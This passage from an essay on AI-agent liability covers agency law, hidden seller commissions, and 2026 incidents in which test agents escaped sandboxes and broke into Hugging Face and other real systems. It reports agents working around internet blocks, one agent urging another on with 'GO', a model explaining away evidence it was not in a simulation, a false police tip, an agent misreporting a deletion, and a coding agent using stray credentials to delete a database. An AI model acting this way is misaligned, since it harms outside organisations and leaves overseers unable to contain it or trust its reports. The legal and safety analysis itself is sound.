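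Disclosure fails when an agent gives a wrong account of its own work. One agent in the same study told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Agents also predict their own costs poorly. In tests by Longju Bai and colleagues, some runs of the same model on the same coding task processed up to 30 times as much text as others, and the amount of text largely determines the price.

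Care requires consistency as well as ability. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading agents and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not produced similar gains in reliability. An agent that solved a task once often failed on another run. Courts also have no professional standard for AI agents comparable to those that licensing rules and malpractice cases have developed over decades for doctors and brokers.

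AI agents fail to follow some lawful instructions and sometimes follow unlawful ones. In one test, models followed fewer than a quarter of the instructions about how to write out their reasoning. The test was narrow and is weak evidence of whether an agent would keep to a spending limit.

Newer models may do better on many of these measures, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures could look different within a year. Better models would not solve the problem Lee raises, however, because a model that follows instructions more reliably will also more reliably follow a hidden instruction to favour a seller.

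This obstacle is also much less serious if the duties fall on the developer. The shop's agent may be unable to explain why it chose a seller, but its developer knows who pays commissions. A developer that can't predict the cost of a task can still offer a fixed price or a maximum, as a builder does.

#### Accountability that does not transfer

The threat of damages does not deter software as it does people, so the law has to hold companies responsible. Cheong and colleagues think this will be difficult because so many companies contribute to the result. Without the system prompt and internal logs, an injured person may not be able to tell whether a developer tested too little, knowingly took a risk, or accepted one danger to avoid a worse one.

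They also reject applying *respondeat superior* directly to AI agents. Under this form of vicarious liability, employers are liable only for acts within the scope of employment. Courts have decided what falls within that scope by asking, for instance, whether an employee was serving a personal purpose or whether the employer could expect such misconduct. In a 1968 case, a court held the US government liable after a drunken sailor returning to his ship damaged a dry dock. These decisions give judges little guidance on AI agents, which don't get drunk or have personal purposes of this kind.

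Cheong and colleagues want legislators to divide duties among the companies involved and let courts presume some facts against a company that controls the evidence. One law they use as a model, California's Talent Agencies Act, forbids talent agents to share fees with the employers who hire their clients. A similar rule for shopping agents would ban the developer's commission outright. Cheong and colleagues also want agents' logs to record each time a company's rule overrides the user's goal. Such a record would reveal an instruction to prefer the seller that pays the commission, though it might miss the influence of a short list of sellers.

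Until the law changes, they want developers to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty of loyalty. This would correct a false impression that the word "agent" may create. But Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure doesn't solve the underlying problem, because users may never see the options their agent rejected. Developers could also use a warning to avoid the duty Lee wants them to have.

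### Dean Ball's case for gradual change

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has more confidence in agency law. In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, written soon after the Supreme Court's 2024 NetChoice decision, he argues that judges should adapt agency law as disputes arise, because nobody can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly criticises the habit of calling for new statutes and agencies whenever a new technology appears.

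Ball would treat AI agents as tools and make users responsible for their agents' actions, including crimes committed on a user's behalf, unless the agent "wildly violates" the scope of its employment. The user agreement, the system prompt and the user's own requests would define that scope. Ball compares this with a mover who hits someone's car on the way to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket. Only the tape was for the job, and courts have long experience of deciding whether the employer must pay in such cases.

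The exception would probably help the owner with the mistake in the mug order. Ordering ten times the quantity at ten times the budget is a wild departure from the instruction, so a court could make the developer bear the loss, although Ball says the result would depend on the facts. Paying $4 for a mug that costs $3.50 elsewhere is not a wild departure, so the owner would be responsible for that purchase and the developer would keep its commission.

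A further difficulty is that the developer writes both the user agreement and the system prompt. If the developer uses the system prompt to make the agent prefer sellers that pay commissions, it could say that the agent did its job as defined. Ball notices part of this problem and suggests that a system prompt might count only if the user knows about it. Ball's framework needs this condition, because without it the shadow principal could decide what the user had agreed to.

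Cheong and colleagues' criticism of *respondeat superior* weakens Ball's proposal less because his test, though it borrows the language of employment, depends mainly on written terms and instructions, which exist for software as well as for people. Ball's position may also have shifted. In a later post on Hyperdimensional, he asked whether the user is always to blame and thought AI could quite possibly end the American software industry's long protection from liability.

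### A new venue for disputes

Ball also proposes a new place to settle disputes, perhaps an arbitration system that uses AI, with a right of appeal to the civil courts. He leaves the details for later. A cheap, quick procedure would suit the shop owner, because a lawsuit could cost more than the loss.

AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* supports the idea that ordinary courts will struggle. It describes a paper by the organisation's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, who expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with expensive and unpredictable results. They want companies and legal institutions to build better arrangements before disputes arise. The AAA-ICDR provides arbitration, so it would benefit from some of those arrangements, but the concern is reasonable. The R Street Institute, a think tank, adds that companies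 often settle even frivolous claims, and that the remaining cases can take so long that the technology changes before they set a precedent.

Arbitration creates a problem for Ball's plan, however. Agency law develops because judges publish decisions that later judges can follow, but arbitration is usually private. If a thousand shop owners settled disputes about commissions in private, the next owner would learn nothing from them. The new venue would therefore need to publish its reasoning. It should also let users bring small claims together, since few people would pursue $250 alone. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that companies already use arbitration clauses and bans on class actions to limit what users can recover.

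### What courts could do without new legislation

A court could apply agency law to the developer by treating the company, instead of its software, as the user's agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes how this might work for companies whose software carries out transactions. The customer would be the principal, and the company would owe the customer the usual duties of an agent. A clause in the terms of service denying any agency relationship would not be decisive, because under the *Restatement* the facts of the relationship matter more than its label.

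Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will take this step, because a principal must be able to control the agent and users have little direct control over a developer. This objection is serious but perhaps not decisive. Clients don't control how their lawyers reason either, but they set goals, give further instructions and can end the relationship. An owner who can do the same with a purchasing service has an argument for agency, though it is weaker if the developer can change the system prompt without asking the owner.

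Winning that argument could also hurt the owner, because the rule on apparent authority could strengthen the seller's claim to payment for all 5,000 mugs. An owner who learned of the mistake and started selling the mugs anyway might have ratified the purchase.

Courts could extend other rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) bases liability for agents partly on the existing rule about people who cause harm through a common design. A court might use that rule against a developer and a seller who planned together to deceive buyers. It would be harder to use against a developer whose agent favoured a seller because of its training.

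But private lawsuits would miss most disloyal steering because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues stress, users usually can't see it and each tends to lose little. A judge can order one developer to hand over its system prompt, but can't require every developer to keep records of its commissions or report serious failures to a regulator. Judges also can't easily create a duty of loyalty that no contract may remove, which the AI AGENT Act would do.

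### Amending agency law

Lee's objection defeats the simplest use of agency law, in which the user is the only principal and the software is the agent. It leaves intact agency law's rules about secret profits and conflicts of interest, which describe the commission well. Those rules need to apply to a company that can disclose the commission and pay it back. Cheong and colleagues' evidence is a strong reason not to place these duties on software, but a much weaker reason to exempt companies from them.

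The best amendment would place the duty of loyalty on the company that offers the agent to the user, even if other companies trained the model or supplied the tools. The user would then know whom to sue, and the company could recover under its contracts from a supplier that caused the problem. It should be liable for hidden payments to its suppliers only if it knew of them or could reasonably have found out. Otherwise, a small developer might be liable for a secret deal made by the company whose model it uses.

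Judges could begin this work in cases where a company clearly offers to act for its customer. Other cases would need a statute, especially those involving agents that are free to use and whose developers are paid by sellers. The statute could still allow commissions if the user agreed to them after learning how they might affect the agent's choices. Some shop owners would accept a slightly worse price on mugs in return for an agent that costs nothing.

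## Agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models that developers were testing entered the real systems of several outside organisations. A duty of loyalty does not protect such outsiders, because it covers only the person an agent works for. In most of these tests the developer was also the deployer and the user, so fewer parties could blame one another than in the mug order.

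### What happened

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and use security flaws. It gave them exercises to solve on isolated computers without internet access, and disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet anyway, looked for answers at Hugging Face, and broke into parts of its live systems, taking login details, some private data and four private code repositories. It also reports that they used four accounts on other services.

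Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents three days later.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. Anthropic had told its Claude models to retrieve hidden information from another machine, in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the models did have access. One reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A third broke into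 a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other when it published. In August it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Google has confirmed similar incidents.

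Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police after Anthropic told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic told them 81 days after the event, going by the date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

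| Incident | When it happened | When the developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October |

### Whether the models had authority

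In agency law, an agent's authority comes from its principal, whereas computer-misuse law requires permission from whoever controls the computer. Anthropic could let a model attack a practice machine, but it could not authorise the model to enter someone else's database. Whatever their instructions were, the models had no permission from the organisations they entered.

It is harder to say whether the models went beyond what their developers had allowed, though OpenAI's agents clearly did, since OpenAI had blocked their internet access and they worked around the block. Some noticed the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An employee cannot get permission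 to break into another company from a colleague who has no power to give it, and the same should hold for software.

Anthropic's instructions were less clear. They told the models to break in and retrieve something, but not which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test environment. A human security tester would probably have asked first. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, and reported that Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A sentence listing the permitted targets might therefore have prevented some of the harm. It might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, which in similar reruns gave up only when it had unambiguous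 evidence that it was on the real internet.

The instruction behind the police tip is closest to the kind that agency law usually deals with. Permission to perform tasks on web pages plausibly includes filling in forms, but nobody would reasonably take it to include giving the police false information about a murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of action its models should not have taken.

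### Who the principal was

OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task. If software could have a principal, it would be OpenAI, and there was no outside user who could share the blame. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares the models to an employee who breaks into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, and says OpenAI would automatically be liable for that employee. A court would first ask whether the break-in was part of the job, and the fact that the employee was trying to complete an assigned task would be some evidence that it was. When software does the same thing, the claim fails before the court reaches that question, because a program can't commit a legal wrong.

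Anthropic shared control with Irregular. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this statement describes how it reviews its mistakes and is not an admission of legal liability. An affected company could sue both, and the contract between Anthropic and Irregular would probably influence who finally paid.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, while testing Mythos 5, deliberately gave it internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Under the rule British regulators apply to companies, the institute would be responsible first, as the deployer. But Anthropic had trained the model and later assessed it as unusually reckless, so holding only the deployer responsible would ignore part of the cause.

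### Whether computer-misuse law applies

The CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, mostly punishes people who enter computers knowingly or intentionally. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in that case, OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's computers, since it was the only user, but that does not show that OpenAI meant to enter them.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, considers three situations. If someone tells an agent to hack a company, the agent is a tool for committing the crime. If the instructions are vague and the agent is known to be good at hacking, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable. If neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the intrusion, criminal intent is much harder to prove. The tests don't fit neatly into any of these situations, because the developers told the agents to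 break into machines, but only practice ones.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at another firm, Ballard Spahr, think prosecutors may have a way around the problem. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a provision on people who recklessly cause damage, and argue that it could be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But the provision covers only someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must still be intentional.

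The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because both defendants deliberately sent their software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker sent out a software update that damaged cars.

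OpenAI saw warning signs before the intrusion, which makes its position worse. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI shut it down and fixed several flaws. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

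Alston & Bird say that ignored warnings could affect whether a court finds criminal intent, and that deliberately avoiding the truth, known as wilful blindness, is no defence. But OpenAI did investigate, and it says the leaders handling the July response did not understand how significant the agents' actions were. If that is true, it looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness, and carelessness alone would not normally be enough for a conviction.

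The company would also be hard to punish under older rules about using others to commit crimes. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* gives the example of a person who orders a dog to attack. The law can treat the attack as the owner's act, but only if the owner intended it. An article in Just Security warns more generally that harm from autonomous AI may leave real victims but "no obvious person to punish".

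*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes treating a model's actions as the company's own and asking whether the model had the required intent. OpenAI would then be responsible as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. The agent's description of the attack as "arguably unauthorized" would be strong evidence of intent.

A model's statements about its beliefs can be unreliable evidence of its intent. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew the claim in September, after experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had explained away clear evidence that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. If guilt depended on a model's intent, courts would also have to determine what the model believed, usually from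 the accused company's own records.

### What the affected organisations could claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue for the cost of investigations, repairs and lost business if their losses are large enough. But victims have to show a violation of the Act, so they face the same difficulty in proving intent as a prosecutor.

Negligence is more promising because it does not require intent. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring them as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A court might well find that leaving out these checks was careless. The affected companies would still have to show that Anthropic owed strangers a duty of care and that the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not bar their claims. One model deleted a company's records, but courts could disagree about whether that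 counts as property damage. Where California's AB 316 applies, Anthropic could not use the model's autonomy as a defense.

Product liability fits these cases poorly because the developers were using the models themselves and had not supplied them to anyone for the tests. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release.

Hugging Face may also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer and might have broken its terms of service. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered may have had no contract with Anthropic. The Philadelphia police have even less recourse, since a tip marked as spam probably did them little harm, and misleading the police is usually an offence only if someone knew the information was false.

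Neither law firm, writing in late July and early August, knew of a court ruling on an unprompted intrusion by an AI agent. Hugging Face's public response was mostly cooperative. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working with the company, although *Developer Liability for Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026) reports that on 1 August he called for companies to be "held accountable" when their models go rogue. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for cyber defenders. A business that gains a useful partner this way has less reason to sue, and without a lawsuit, courts set no precedent that other victims could use.

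The best-known official response is the ICO's enquiries in Britain. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not widen the law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position should discourage companies from blaming their software, as Air Canada tried to do, but it does not give Hugging Face a legal claim.

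### Liability gaps and agents without owners

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) suggests that liability may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, but that it works only if victims can win.

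Several experts doubt that existing liability law is adequate for AI agents. Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Rossini, writing in December, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Cohen and colleagues are more confident in existing law and think companies that test agents with reduced safeguards may already face criminal and civil liability. They advise companies on this risk, so they have some reason to stress it.

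The incidents mostly support Rossini and Weil. It was clear which developer's models had broken in, but every obvious legal claim against the developer has a serious weakness. If the developer is this hard to hold liable when it also ran the test, it will be even harder to hold liable when another company deploys the model.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center worry about agents that have no responsible owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their proposal, which borrows from medieval English animal law to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, while software that controls a car is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Freely copied, low-risk models are like foxes,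 which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous systems that no one controls are like wolves.

OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, which Farrar presents as a version of the wolf scenario, were more like an escaped pit bull, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. The common law usually makes the owner of a dog known to be dangerous pay for the injuries it causes, without proof of intent or carelessness. A similar rule would suit a developer that had seen its agents escape in May and ran them again in July.

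The wolf scenario may become more realistic. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match its agents' abilities. If someone ran such a model on rented computers under a false name, Hugging Face might never learn whom to sue.

### Evidence that the developers chose to look for

Even when an agent has an owner, the victim may not know who it is. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen login details and other traces to confirm that they were investigating the same intrusion. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know there had been an intrusion. American laws on data breaches generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the breach.

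Anthropic could trace its incidents because it had kept records of its tests and decided to search them, scanning about 481 million records in its second search. Ordinary liability law did not require it to keep or search these records, and may even discourage a search that produces evidence against the company. This is a weakness in the view that general law is enough, because courts can apply negligence law to a break-in only after someone has kept the logs, traced the break-in and told the victim. Kolt's visibility principle addresses this problem, although identifiers would help only if agents could not remove them.

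*Acting with AI* would make logs the main evidence in such cases, so that a court could find where an agent departed from its authorised task. The incidents support this, but the logs need careful reading. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Records of what an agent did are more useful than its explanations, and an outside investigator should be able to see both. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is investigating Anthropic's incidents, but its access comes from an agreement with Anthropic.

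The incidents also challenge Desai and Riedl's expectation that ordinary software can limit what agents do. Anthropic's agents entered real systems in tests where nobody had checked that a limit was in place. OpenAI had a limit enforced by software, but its agents found a way through it. Companies may therefore need several independent limits and someone with the power to stop a test at the first sign of trouble.

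### Why tests are a poor guide to shopping disputes

These tests differed from ordinary use in ways that matter for liability. The developers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that protections on one of its newer models would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests also involved no customer who had accepted terms of service, set a budget or ignored a warning.

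A failure at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is a better comparison for the mug order. According to Brinsa, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a login while working for PocketOS in late April. It tried to fix the problem with credentials it found in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's main database. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. PocketOS had chosen to use the agent, Cursor had built it, Anthropic had supplied the model, and a cloud provider had accepted the command. Any claim would depend on their contracts, who had left the credentials where the agent could find them, and whether PocketOS should have kept safer backups.
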